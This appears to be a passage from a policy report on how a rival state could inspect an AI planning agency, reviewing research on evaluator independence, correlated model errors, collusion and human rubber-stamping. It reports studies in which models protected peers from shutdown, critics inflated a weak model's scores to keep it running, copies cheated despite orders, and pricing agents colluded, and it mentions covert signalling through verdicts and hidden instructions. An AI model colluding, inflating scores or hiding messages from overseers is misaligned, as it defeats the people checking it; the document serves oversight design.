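Researchers have asked a similar question about single models. A reasoning model writes out steps before it answers, and the steps may or may not affect the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call a step decorative if it has almost no effect. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. On a set of mathematics problems, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large Chinese model, were decorative. In some decorative steps, a model appeared to check its own work, so a check that looks careful may have almost no effect on the answer.

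The reasons a model gives can also come after the decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity and the decision changed, the model often justified the new decision. An evaluator could similarly reject a blockade for reasons that its report leaves out. So besides reversing the verdict, inspectors should change facts in the plan, such as who fires first, and check whether the evaluator's verdict changes accordingly.

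Han and colleagues inserted flawed reasoning for a wrong answer into 12 models, using 7,186 problems. They counted only the cases in which the insertion contradicted the model's own position, because a model that already agreed with it would give the same answer either way. They judged 49.7% of outputs unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning and the answer disagreed without explanation, and less often because the insertion had no effect. Inspectors should likewise distinguish an evaluator that is unreliable because its report contradicts its verdict from one whose verdicts have no effect because everybody ignores them.

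Editing a model's written reasoning can also exaggerate how much that reasoning influences its answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, look up chains of invented facts and write down each link. When they changed a link in the text, the model gave the answer the change implied 88.2% of the time, compared with 76.9% when they left the text alone and changed the model's internal activity at the same point. The gap was widest on the easiest problems, at about 20 percentage points. This is probably because a model can reread an altered transcript and follow it, even if it originally reached the answer in another way.

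Reversal tests could therefore overstate how much an evaluator matters, especially when one model fills several roles and could have selected a plan before writing the verdict. The risk is smaller when separate systems exchange written verdicts, because they normally influence each other through that text. The models tested were small and the tasks artificial, so the size of the gap may be different in a planning agency.

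### Removing an evaluator

In a removal test, inspectors run the same month's plans through two copies of the agency and compare the menus. In one copy, they replace a particular evaluator with a stand-in that rejects the same number of plans at random. This is better than deleting the evaluator, because more plans get through when fewer systems can reject them, and inspectors could not separate that effect from the loss of the evaluator's judgement. If the menu from the copy with the stand-in contains no more forbidden plans than the other menu, the evaluator's judgement was adding little that the other evaluators did not already supply.

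That leaves the problem of several evaluators that all veto the same blockade, so that removing any one changes nothing. Zhao and colleagues faced the same problem with reasoning steps that repeat each other, and they solved it by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps disrupted. Inspectors could test each evaluator with the other four working and then on its own. Let N be the change in the chance of stopping the plan when the other four are working, and S the change when none of them is. An adapted version of their score is

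½(|N| + |S|).

If five evaluators would all veto the blockade, N is 0 and S is 1 for each, so each scores 0.5. An evaluator scores 0 if the software ignores its vetoes.

Shah uses another measure, the Shapley value, which averages what each part adds across every possible order of adding the parts. Each of the five evaluators would get a fifth of the credit. Shah tested the method on a simulated failure that occurred only if two steps both went wrong, and the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and almost nothing to a third. The Shapley value is easier to interpret because the shares add up to the total effect, but computing it takes many more runs.

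Removal also misses any plans that the proposers have stopped writing because one evaluator always rejects them. Inspectors would have to let the proposers run for several simulated months without that evaluator and see whether those plans come back.

### How much a working critic changes

Experiments on AI planners give a rough idea of what a removal test should find when a critic has real influence. An early design was LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They doubted that language models could plan reliably or check their own plans, so they had a model propose plans and external critics check them. In a follow-up on travel planning, *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), the model revised each plan until every critic agreed or ten rounds had passed. Such a limit could leave a critic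 with no real influence, so inspectors should ask what the host's software does with a plan if a critic still objects after the last round.

Discussion among critics may add less than it appears to. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave questions from seven benchmarks to five copies of a small model. The copies either answered separately and voted, or read each other's answers and revised their own over several rounds.

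| Model | One copy alone | Best debate setting | Simple vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

On average, voting without discussion beat every form of debate. Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which a round of debate can move one copy's belief towards or away from the right answer, but leaves it unchanged on average. Debate did slightly better on some subjects, including medicine for Qwen, and it improved when the researchers gave correct answers more influence. Still, someone who compared debate only with a single copy would have credited the discussion with a gain that came from having five answers. An inspecting state could make the same mistake if a host's five evaluators hold a long, well-documented discussion before they vote. The fair comparison is with the same five evaluators voting without discussion.

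Recent planners depend more clearly on their critics. *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) reports an average success rate of 90.83% for the full system and 81.67% without the stage that criticises and repairs plans. Removing a special training method instead lowered the rate by only about four points. A nine-point effect is large enough to matter, but inspectors could still miss it. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need to run about 220 plans with the critic and 220 without, and each set would be slightly larger than the maritime agency's monthly output.

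The effect also varies with the task. *Write Once, Plan Many* (2026), a study of planning from images, removed or replaced four parts of its system in turn. Each change lowered average success by 19.7 to 36.7 percentage points. On the simplest group of problems, however, the system still solved everything after three of the changes, and did worse only when it picked among candidate plans at random instead of evaluating them. If a host let inspectors remove an evaluator only during a quiet month, when the plans were just patrol timetables, it could make a vital evaluator look useless or hide its failures on harder plans.

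A critic's place in the process matters too. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, compared assistants with no critic, with a critic that read the first plan, and with a critic that read the finished analysis. How much a critic helped or hurt depended on the underlying model. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) kept the draft and the reviser the same but replaced a small critic with a larger one. The larger critic did not reliably lead to better revisions, and the reviser sometimes followed its advice less faithfully. A host could therefore buy the best evaluator available and see little change in its plans, even if no one intended to ignore it.

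These experiments counted how often a system solved a problem or improved a text, and none measured restraint. An evaluator might pass every ordinary removal test by catching flaws that the planners then fix, such as a fuel shortage in a blockade plan, even if the software ignores its objections to the blockade itself. Inspectors should therefore compare how many forbidden plans reach the menu with and without the evaluator, and leave the host to judge the plans' quality.

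An evaluator can also pass a removal test without being a separate system. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) tested a model that criticised and revised its own plans for Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks. The model's success rate rose from 56.2% at the first step to 79.7% at the eleventh, better than the early doubts about self-checking would have suggested. If a host used one model to write and judge its plans, removing the judging stage could likewise make a clear difference, even if the model had the same blind spots in both roles.

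## Checking that the evaluators are independent of the proposers

Suppose a proposer in the maritime agency writes a plan to board a trawler in the channel east of the northern reef. The host's criteria ban boarding foreign vessels in disputed waters. But the proposer and the evaluator both learned from official charts and speeches that the channel belongs to the host, so the evaluator passes the plan. It would have vetoed any plan it recognised as forbidden, but here it provides no check on the proposer because neither recognises that the channel is disputed.

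An evaluator could also share the proposer's aims and knowingly pass a forbidden plan. Researchers have much less evidence of this than of shared blind spots, which can let a forbidden plan through even if the systems don't cooperate.

### Three evaluators with one blind spot

Suppose three evaluators each miss 10% of bad plans, and a bad plan reaches the menu only if all three miss it. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of bad plans (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) reach the menu.

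Now suppose that 5% of bad plans fall in a blind spot common to all three. Each evaluator still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the other bad plans. The share that all three miss is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.0%.

A 5% miss rate is 50 times as high as a 0.1% rate. If the proposers write ten forbidden plans a month, about six a year get through at 5%, compared with about one every eight years at 0.1%. Adding two more evaluators with the same blind spot would leave the rate at 5%.

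Inspectors who tested the evaluators one at a time could not tell these cases apart, because each evaluator catches 90% of bad plans in both. They need to count the seeded plans that all three miss. They should also avoid writing the seeded plans with a similar model, which might never produce one that falls in the blind spot.

Comparing the evaluators in pairs is also not enough to show how often they all miss the same bad plan. For example, two agencies might each test three evaluators on 100 bad plans. In the first agency, all three evaluators miss the same five plans, and each also misses five that the other two catch. In the second, evaluators A and B miss five plans that C catches, A and C miss five that B catches, and B and C miss five that A catches. In both agencies, each evaluator misses ten plans and each pair has five misses in common, but five plans get past all three evaluators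 in the first agency and none do in the second. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail.

The voting rule also affects how many bad plans get through. If a plan needs approval from only two of the three evaluators, the first agency still lets five bad plans through, but the second lets through 15. A host may prefer majority voting anyway, because letting any one evaluator veto a plan blocks more good ones. If each evaluator independently rejects 10% of acceptable plans by mistake, a single-veto rule loses 27% of them and a majority rule loses about 3%. An agency that discards 195 of its 200 plans every month can probably accept the stricter rule's extra losses.

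### How similar the mistakes of language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. A host that replaced its evaluators with better ones might therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder for another evaluator to catch.

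Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, the five evaluators in the maritime agency would be equivalent to just under two, and adding more evaluators would never raise the total above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of those items may have been debatable, since the answer key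 was the majority view of 100 people.

Chen's mathematics problems had definite answers, and the models were newer. Of the 330 problems, 17 went unsolved by all 67 models, which came from 21 providers. That is 5.2%, with a plausible range of 3.0% to 8.1%, whereas a standard estimate based on pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. These results make the 5% in the three-evaluator example look reasonable, though sentence pairs and mathematics problems are very different from naval plans.

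Legal questions are closer to what some of the host's evaluators would do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. These results favour letting any one evaluator stop a plan, if the host can tolerate the resulting mistaken objections.

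These studies all relied on an answer key, which the two states might not be able to agree on. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) offers a partial solution, which is to give each model a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models both accept both, they must share an error. Inspectors could ask the evaluators whether a plan puts people ashore on the northern reef, and separately whether it keeps everyone off. In the experiments, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers. It can't expose consistent errors, so evaluators would pass if they all wrongly accepted that the eastern channel belongs to the host and rejected the opposite claim.

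### Evaluators that favour familiar work

An evaluator may also overrate plans from its own model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers to each. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight models showed this bias, even though the researchers had hidden which model wrote each answer. Revealing the names reduced it slightly. A host therefore can't solve the problem by removing the proposers' names from their plans.

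Precise criteria do not remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used requirements that a program could check, such as an instruction to use no commas. When an answer failed a requirement, some models were over 50% more likely to mark it as passing if they had written it. On a coding test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook its own failures as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 judged 97% of the requirements correctly, so it made few errors of any kind, but even rare errors matter to a rival worried about a single blockade.

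Using a different model from the same developer only partly solves the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges gave answers from their own model family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did, even though no model judged its own answers. Familiarity is a likely reason, because the judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. A host could try having an unrelated model rewrite every plan in the same style before evaluation, although this might remove details that the evaluators need.

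Inspectors could measure favouritism in the maritime agency by having every evaluator score the same plans. They should compare different evaluators' scores for the same proposer, rather than one evaluator's scores for different proposers. Awuni and colleagues found that the second comparison mostly reflected the quality of the answers. It made the Qwen model family look heavily biased and the Yi family look almost fair, although the two were equally biased.

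### Whether the systems might cooperate

Drexler's proposal depends on AI systems not colluding to deceive their users. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists six conditions that make such collusion easier or harder. Each suggests a question for inspectors.

| Condition | Collusion is easier when | Question for the host |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Only a few systems need to take part | How many different models, not counting copies, write and judge the plans? |
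| Sensitivity to defectors | Some systems can collude without the rest | Can one objection stop a plan? |
| Similarity | The systems have similar histories and objectives | Who trained each system, on what data, and what did the training reward? |
| Communication | Any system can send messages to any other | What can a proposer send to an evaluator besides the plan? |
| Repetition | The same systems deal with each other repeatedly and can observe past actions | Do the evaluators remember earlier plans and who wrote them? |
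| Shared knowledge | All the systems know that these conditions hold | What does the host tell the systems about each other? |

Adding evaluators helps prevent collusion only if one refusal is enough to stop it. Suppose each of five evaluators independently has a 50% chance of going along with a dishonest proposer. If one objection stops a plan, the proposer succeeds about 3% of the time, but under majority voting it succeeds half the time. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, had copies of a model play a quiz game with orders not to share answers. A copy needed only one partner to cheat, and the average cheating rate across five models rose from 17% with two copies to 56% with 128. Mixing two different models lowered the rate.

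Pricing experiments allow a broader test of Drexler's list, because sellers that collude can keep prices above the competitive level. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI sellers compete with each other and changed one condition at a time.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar AI agents | 22% |
| Three | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
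| Five | 3% |
| Two, one with less access to market data | 7% |
| Two, one larger than the other | 21% |
| One AI agent and one simpler learning program, fixed after training | 2% |

Having more sellers, giving them unequal information and using a different kind of algorithm all weakened collusion, as Drexler would expect, although three sellers did better than two. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing models from different vendors in a market did not in itself reduce collusion. Pricing is a poor match for evaluation, since sellers have an obvious reason to want high prices and evaluators need not gain anything from a bad plan. Still, these results suggest that inspectors should not count two brands of language model as very different systems.

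Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control, thinks arrangements like Drexler's would fail against much more capable systems. He argued in reply to Drexler that if 20 systems far more intelligent than people could all do better by cooperating, it would be arrogant to expect them not to. Such systems might predict each other's behaviour well enough to cooperate without exchanging messages. Giving them different goals would not be enough to prevent this, because they could still prefer dividing the gains to letting humans switch them off. Only exactly opposed goals might give one system a reason to betray another, and Yudkowsky doubted that developers could control goals so precisely. He also thought it dangerous to have AI systems try to catch each other lying, because this requires them to reason about deception.

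Drexler replied that this argument assumes unified minds with lasting goals, but that a system can perform a task extremely well without being one. Language models learn to predict text, and can imitate an agent without having lasting aims. A system that answers one question at a time, with no memory of the last, has little opportunity to build an alliance. Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails does not refute him. Yudkowsky conceded that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but doubted that they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards.

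David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who has proposed his own version of an open agency, takes a position between Drexler and Yudkowsky. He finds Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups of systems. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that when two systems face each other without constraints, as in a debate between two AIs, collusion becomes almost certain as they approach superintelligence. His design relies on clever AI only for speed, because a separate procedure checks that the results are correct.

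Some recent experiments partly support Yudkowsky's worry. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that leading models sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that some models acting as critics inflated a weak model's scores to keep it running. The researchers do not know why, and role-playing is one possible explanation. The models gave one-sided help in an artificial setting, which falls well short of a conspiracy. Still, the results give the host a good reason not to tell an evaluator that low scores will lead to a proposer's removal.

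Inspectors can judge the maritime agency without settling the dispute about superintelligence. Even if Drexler is right that safe arrangements exist, the host may not have built one. If one model fills every role, the agency would have none of the variety his argument depends on, and Drexler himself advises that people may need to treat the model's copies as one source of information. If the evaluators remember past plans, they also lack the short, separate tasks he relies on.

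### Making the evaluators more independent

The host could buy its evaluators from different suppliers. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for what this is worth. If two evaluators miss shares p₁ and p₂ of bad plans, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both miss

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one set of their tests, pairs of models from the same family had an average correlation of 0.36, and pairs from different families 0.26. For two evaluators that each miss 10%, switching from the same family to different families would therefore reduce joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the same family but halving each evaluator's error rate would reduce them to 2.0%. The measured benefit of mixing families was smaller still, as joint errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgements but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Mixing families does more to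 reduce favouritism. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five families was less biased than its members, though some bias remained. They add that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers use similar data or train one model on another's output.

Different training data would address the blind spot more directly. An evaluator trained on the other state's charts, foreign court rulings and reports of past collisions would be more likely to notice that the eastern channel is disputed. The experiments above did not isolate the effect of training data, so we don't know how much this would help. General-purpose models are also trained on much the same public text, and a little extra material may not change their judgments. The host might do better to add a different kind of evaluator, in the spirit of Davidad's design. For example, a simple program could compare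 each planned position with an agreed list of disputed waters. It would miss many problems, but a persuasive description of the plan could not mislead it.

Putting the proposers and evaluators under separate ministries would mainly help prevent them from sharing aims. If the navy ran the proposers and the foreign ministry ran the evaluators, navy staff who wanted a plan approved could not retrain the systems that judged it. Each ministry could also withhold some information from the other's systems, which the pricing experiments suggest would make collusion harder. But if both ministries licensed the same model, their systems would have the same blind spots. Both ministries would also still answer to the president.

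The most radical remedy would be to let the inspecting state nominate one of the evaluators, which goes further than Drexler's idea of adversarial critics. The rival has a strong incentive to look for what the host's own evaluators overlook. Suppose the host's three evaluators each catch 90% of bad plans but share a blind spot, while the nominee catches 70% of bad plans both inside and outside it. If any evaluator can stop a plan, adding the nominee cuts the share of bad plans that get through from 5.0% to 1.5%. A fourth evaluator from the host that also caught 90% of bad plans but had the same blind spot would barely reduce the 5.0%. The benefit of the nominee would shrink if it were another large language model with the usual blind spots.

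A host would have strong reasons to refuse. The nominee would have to read secret plans and could leak them. Even if it could only approve or reject, its verdicts on 200 plans a month could carry 200 bits, enough for a message of about 25 characters. It might also contain a hidden instruction to reject everything during a crisis, when the host could lose the reefs by doing nothing. The host's leaders would also have to explain at home why they had given an adversary a veto over their navy.

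Some of these objections have partial answers. The host could run the nominee on its own sealed computers and tell the rival only how many plans it had rejected over the year, which would convey about 11 bits of information. The two states could limit the nominee's veto to plans that start a fight, leaving the host free to respond to an attack. Or they could choose a model from a third country, with each side striking unacceptable candidates from a list. But each concession would weaken the rival's assurance. An annual total would not show whether the host obeyed the verdicts, and a host that ran the model on its own machines could study it until its proposers learned what it missed.

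The inspecting state might also hesitate, because it would have to hand over a model that reflects what it considers dangerous, and the host could cite the nominee's approval if a plan went wrong. A nominee that only gave advice would be easier for both governments to accept. The host's officials would receive its objections alongside the menu and have to record their reasons for overriding them, but they could still choose the plan.

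## Judging whether the human selectors really choose

An evaluator's objection protects the rival only if the people who receive it can refuse the plan and sometimes do. In the maritime agency, those people are the three officials. Inspectors can rerun a decision on a copy of an AI system, but they can't wipe an official's memory and ask again, so they rely more on records of what the officials did.

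| Record | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | How often the officials say no | Nobody may be sending them anything they would refuse |
| Time per decision | Choices too quick for anyone to have read the plans | An open file does not mean that anyone is reading it |
| Requests for changes | Which objections altered a plan | Somebody else may have drafted the request |
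| Departures from the AI's ranking | Whether the officials apply a standard of their own | A departure may be a mistake, or staged |
| Later careers of officials who refused | What a refusal costs | There are few cases, and a host can disguise a punishment |

Review time is most useful for showing that an official did not read the plans. If a menu has five plans, each with 40 pages of 500 words, an official reading 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours to read them all. An official who closed the file after ten minutes did not read the plans, and probably relied on a summary. Inspectors should then ask who wrote the summary. A long review is much weaker evidence that the official weighed the plans. Comparing review times across decisions helps, because people usually take longer over close calls. An official who spends the same ten minutes on every menu probably isn't weighing the options.

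Because the officials make only 12 choices a year, it takes a long time to learn much from how often they agree with the AI's ranking. Even officials who judge independently and reject the top-ranked plan one time in five have a 7% chance (0.8¹²) of choosing it every time in a year. Rejecting the AI's recommendation isn't always a sign of good judgement either. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

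### Why a 99% approval rate is ambiguous

Suppose the three officials also sign the individual orders that carry out a plan, 100 a month, and approve 99 of them. Let b be the share of orders that break the officials' declared criteria, and r the chance that the officials refuse such an order. If they never refuse an acceptable order, the approval rate is

1 − br.

An approval rate of 99% means only that the officials refuse 1% of orders. Perhaps half of the orders break the criteria and the officials refuse one in 50 of those. Or perhaps only one order in 100 breaks the criteria, because the proposers have learned not to send such orders, and the officials always refuse it. The approval rate is the same in both cases, but the officials have almost no control in the first and firm control in the second.

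Social scientists call this problem *observational equivalence*: two explanations predict the same observations, so more of those observations cannot distinguish them. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran faced it when they studied the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law. Many scholars had concluded that the agency was out of control because Congress rarely held hearings on it and barely examined its budgets and appointments. In their 1982 article *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, Weingast and Moran pointed out that Congress would behave the same way if it had firm control. If Congress could punish the agency through its budget and appointments, the agency would take care not to provoke Congress, and hearings would seldom be necessary.

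They therefore looked for a prediction that differed between the two explanations. If Congress was in control, the agency's work should change when the relevant legislators' preferences changed. They measured the preferences of the Senate subcommittee overseeing the FTC by its members' ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. Between 1964 and 1976, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer lending law, and a smaller share under an older law protecting small businesses, when the subcommittee's ratings were higher.

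The subcommittee's membership turned over almost completely after the 1976 election, and its average rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979. The agency had many cases under way and could not change course at once. Congress held hostile public hearings and curbed the agency's powers only after the subcommittee had changed. Weingast and Moran saw the hearings as the new subcommittee's way of reversing its predecessor's policy, rather than as a late reaction to years of disobedience.

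Their fuller statistical treatment, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), became a standard reference. Terry Moe, another political scientist, later objected that the argument neglected the president and the agency's own leaders. The evidence is also ambiguous, because public support for consumer protection may have influenced both the senators and the agency, and their preferences would then move together even if neither controlled the other. An inspecting state would face the same difficulty if it saw the maritime officials and the proposers grow more cautious in the same month, since a frightening incident at sea could have affected both.

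### A surveillance court that almost never refuses

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may conduct certain wiretaps and searches for foreign intelligence. Critics have long cited its approval rate of over 99% as evidence that it is a rubber stamp. In letters to senators, Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, replied that this rate counted only final applications.

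He described what happens before the government files a final application. The government normally submits a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff reviews the draft, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge forms a preliminary view, which the staff pass on to the government. The government can then add information, narrow its request, ask for a hearing, or give up. By the time it files the final application, it usually knows how the judge will rule.

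Over three months in 2013, when the court began counting, it found that its questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. American law has since required annual figures on applications granted, modified and denied, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes in its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. For 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gave Congress figures for both final and draft applications. The court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and modified eight of the proposed orders. But of 257 draft applications for surveillance or searches, it granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The share that went through unchanged was therefore 61%, rather than the 97% that the final applications suggest.

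The higher figure for changes does not prove that the court is tough. Stephen Vladeck, a law professor quoted by the technology magazine CIO, called the 24.4% "practically useless" unless we know what kind of changes the judges demanded. Walton acknowledged that it could be a judgement call whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. Texas Public Radio (2013) noted from his letters that the court's staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week, which could look like the two are working too closely together. Frequent meetings could mean that the court is stopping bad requests early, or that it is teaching the government how to get them approved.

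A comparison with other courts doesn't settle the matter either. Walton noted that judges had failed to authorise only five of 13,593 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 2008 and 2012. An approval rate that high may be normal when lawyers know the rules, or it may mean that judges are lenient about wiretaps in general.

For the maritime agency, inspectors should ask for drafts as well as final orders, and for notes of any calls between the officials' staff and the planning office. They should also separate changes that limit what the host can do, such as cutting a patrol from ten days to three or taking the boarding team off the ship, from changes that don't, such as adding a paragraph of legal justification. If 39% of drafts change but nearly all the changes are of the second kind, the officials are editing the host's plans more than restraining them.

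### Amendments in authoritarian parliaments

Even a change that matters may not come from the person who formally made it. Noble (2015), in *Rethinking ‘Rubber Stamps’*, found that Russia's parliament did amend government bills, contrary to the common belief that parliaments in authoritarian states pass them quickly and unchanged. However, the amendments largely did not originate with the legislators.

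Noble compared the original and final texts of 837 bills that the Russian president or government submitted and that became law between 2008 and 2013. According to his summary in The Conversation, bills were normally amended, sometimes drastically. One two-page bill on registering aircraft was a 65-page document full of tax rules four months later. Noble traced where the changes came from and found that ministers and other members of the executive were continuing their own disputes in parliament. Some had agreed to introduce a bill before settling its details, and others had discovered a rival ministry's bill only when it reached parliament. An inspector who counted amendments would have mistaken the Duma, the lower house, for a powerful body.

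Parliaments elsewhere fit the same description. *Legislatures and Policy Making in Authoritarian Regimes* (Williamson and Magaloni, 2020) covers authoritarian countries from 1946 to 2010. In more than 80% of the years covered, new laws legally required the legislature's approval, and in more than 90% governments always or usually respected such requirements. Yet legislators had paid policy staff in under a third of those years, and strong committees that shaped policy were rare. In China, powerful agencies have used weak legislators as proxies to submit proposals.

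Suppose the maritime officials return a plan with 30 amendments. If the foreign ministry drafted all 30, the officials are passing on the ministry's decisions. Inspectors could find this out by comparing the amendments with earlier ministry papers, or by asking each official in private to explain a few of the amendments.

Even then, the officials could still be useful to the rival. Noble's *Authoritarian Amendments* (2020) argues that competing factions use a legislature to monitor each other and enforce their bargains, because a bill has to pass through several public stages. A foreign ministry that can use the officials to delay a naval plan may restrain the host more effectively than three independent people with no allies. But the rival would lose this protection once the foreign ministry and the navy agreed.

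A selector may also approve plans out of fear. In December 1968, under military rule, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies refused to let the government prosecute a member who had criticised the army. The government closed Congress the next day. According to Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, such rebellions usually brought swift repercussions, but as the regime opened up, the repercussions became milder and the rebellions more frequent. A run of approvals just after a crackdown may therefore be weaker evidence of real choice than the same run ten years later.

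Inspectors should ask for a list of every official who has refused a plan or order and find out where each was working two years later. With only three posts to study, they may have just one or two cases, and the host can describe a dismissal as a routine transfer. Knowing what happened to the refused plan would also help. If it returned a month later under a new name and a new official approved it, the refusal had little lasting effect.

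### Changing the criteria and watching the proposals

The simplest way to separate b from r is to control b. If inspectors insert 20 orders that break the declared criteria and the officials refuse 18, then r is about 90%, and the 99% approval rate implies that b is only about 1.1%. The officials would then look like real selectors whose proposers know what they will refuse. If they refuse none of the 20, they would look like they approve whatever they are given, even with the same approval rate. These seeded orders need the same disguise and safety check as seeded plans.

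Inspectors could instead follow Weingast and Moran and change what the selectors want. The two governments might agree that, starting in a month chosen by lot, the selectors will refuse any order that sends a patrol within a mile of the northern reef after dark. Because the month is random, an outside event is unlikely to coincide with the change and explain the results.

If the planning office hears of the new rule, it can rewrite the proposers' instructions, and the orders will change without a single refusal. That would show that the planning office follows the rule, but not that the officials would enforce it. If only the officials know, the proposers can learn the rule only from refusals. Suppose that 15% of the usual orders would break the rule. Officials who approve almost everything would leave the approval rate at 99%. Officials who refuse such orders would cut it to about 84% in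 the first month, and it would climb back as the proposers adapted. With 100 orders a month, a fall of that size would be hard to miss. The fall would correspond to the hearings of 1979, when the FTC had not yet adjusted to its new overseers.

Tightening a rule is a better test than relaxing one. Proposers that have stopped sending a type of order may not learn that the officials would now accept it, so relaxing the rule could change nothing even if the officials had full authority.

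The officials could still mislead the inspectors by enforcing the rule for a few months and then going back to signing everything. A retirement is harder to stage. When one of the three officials retires, inspectors can compare the plans and orders from the six months before and after. If a cautious official replaces a bold one and nothing changes, either that post has little influence or the other two were already deciding.

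Inspectors could test whether the officials merely follow the AI's recommendation by giving them practice menus and swapping the labels on the two highest-ranked plans half the time. Officials with their own standards would mostly choose the same plan whichever label it carried. If they chose the plan labelled first in 36 of 40 menus, they would mostly be following the ranking. Forty real menus would take more than three years, so the test has to be an exercise, and officials may be more careful in an exercise than in their routine work.

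A high approval rate could also reflect persuasive writing by the proposers. Inspectors could have someone outside the agency rewrite a sample of approved orders as plain lists of ships, places and permitted actions, then show the lists to the officials' deputies. If the deputies refused many orders that the officials had approved, the inspectors would need to look more closely at how the orders had been presented.

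### How people review AI recommendations

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users of the company's programming agent approved 97% of its requests for permission to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. This suggests that people may treat a stream of small requests as a formality but read a proposal that seems to deserve their attention. The maritime officials might likewise choose carefully from the monthly menu and then sign 100 orders without much thought, even though one of those orders could put a boarding party on a trawler.

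Anthropic also had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If each of the three officials had a 13.6% chance of catching a dangerous order, and any one of them could stop it, together they would stop about 35% of dangerous orders. At 5% each, they would stop about 14%. Both figures assume the officials read independently, which is optimistic if each expects the others to be careful.

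An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing human approval with that check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake than a naval official would. But the gap is so large that an inspecting state should not assume a human signature is the agency's strongest safeguard.

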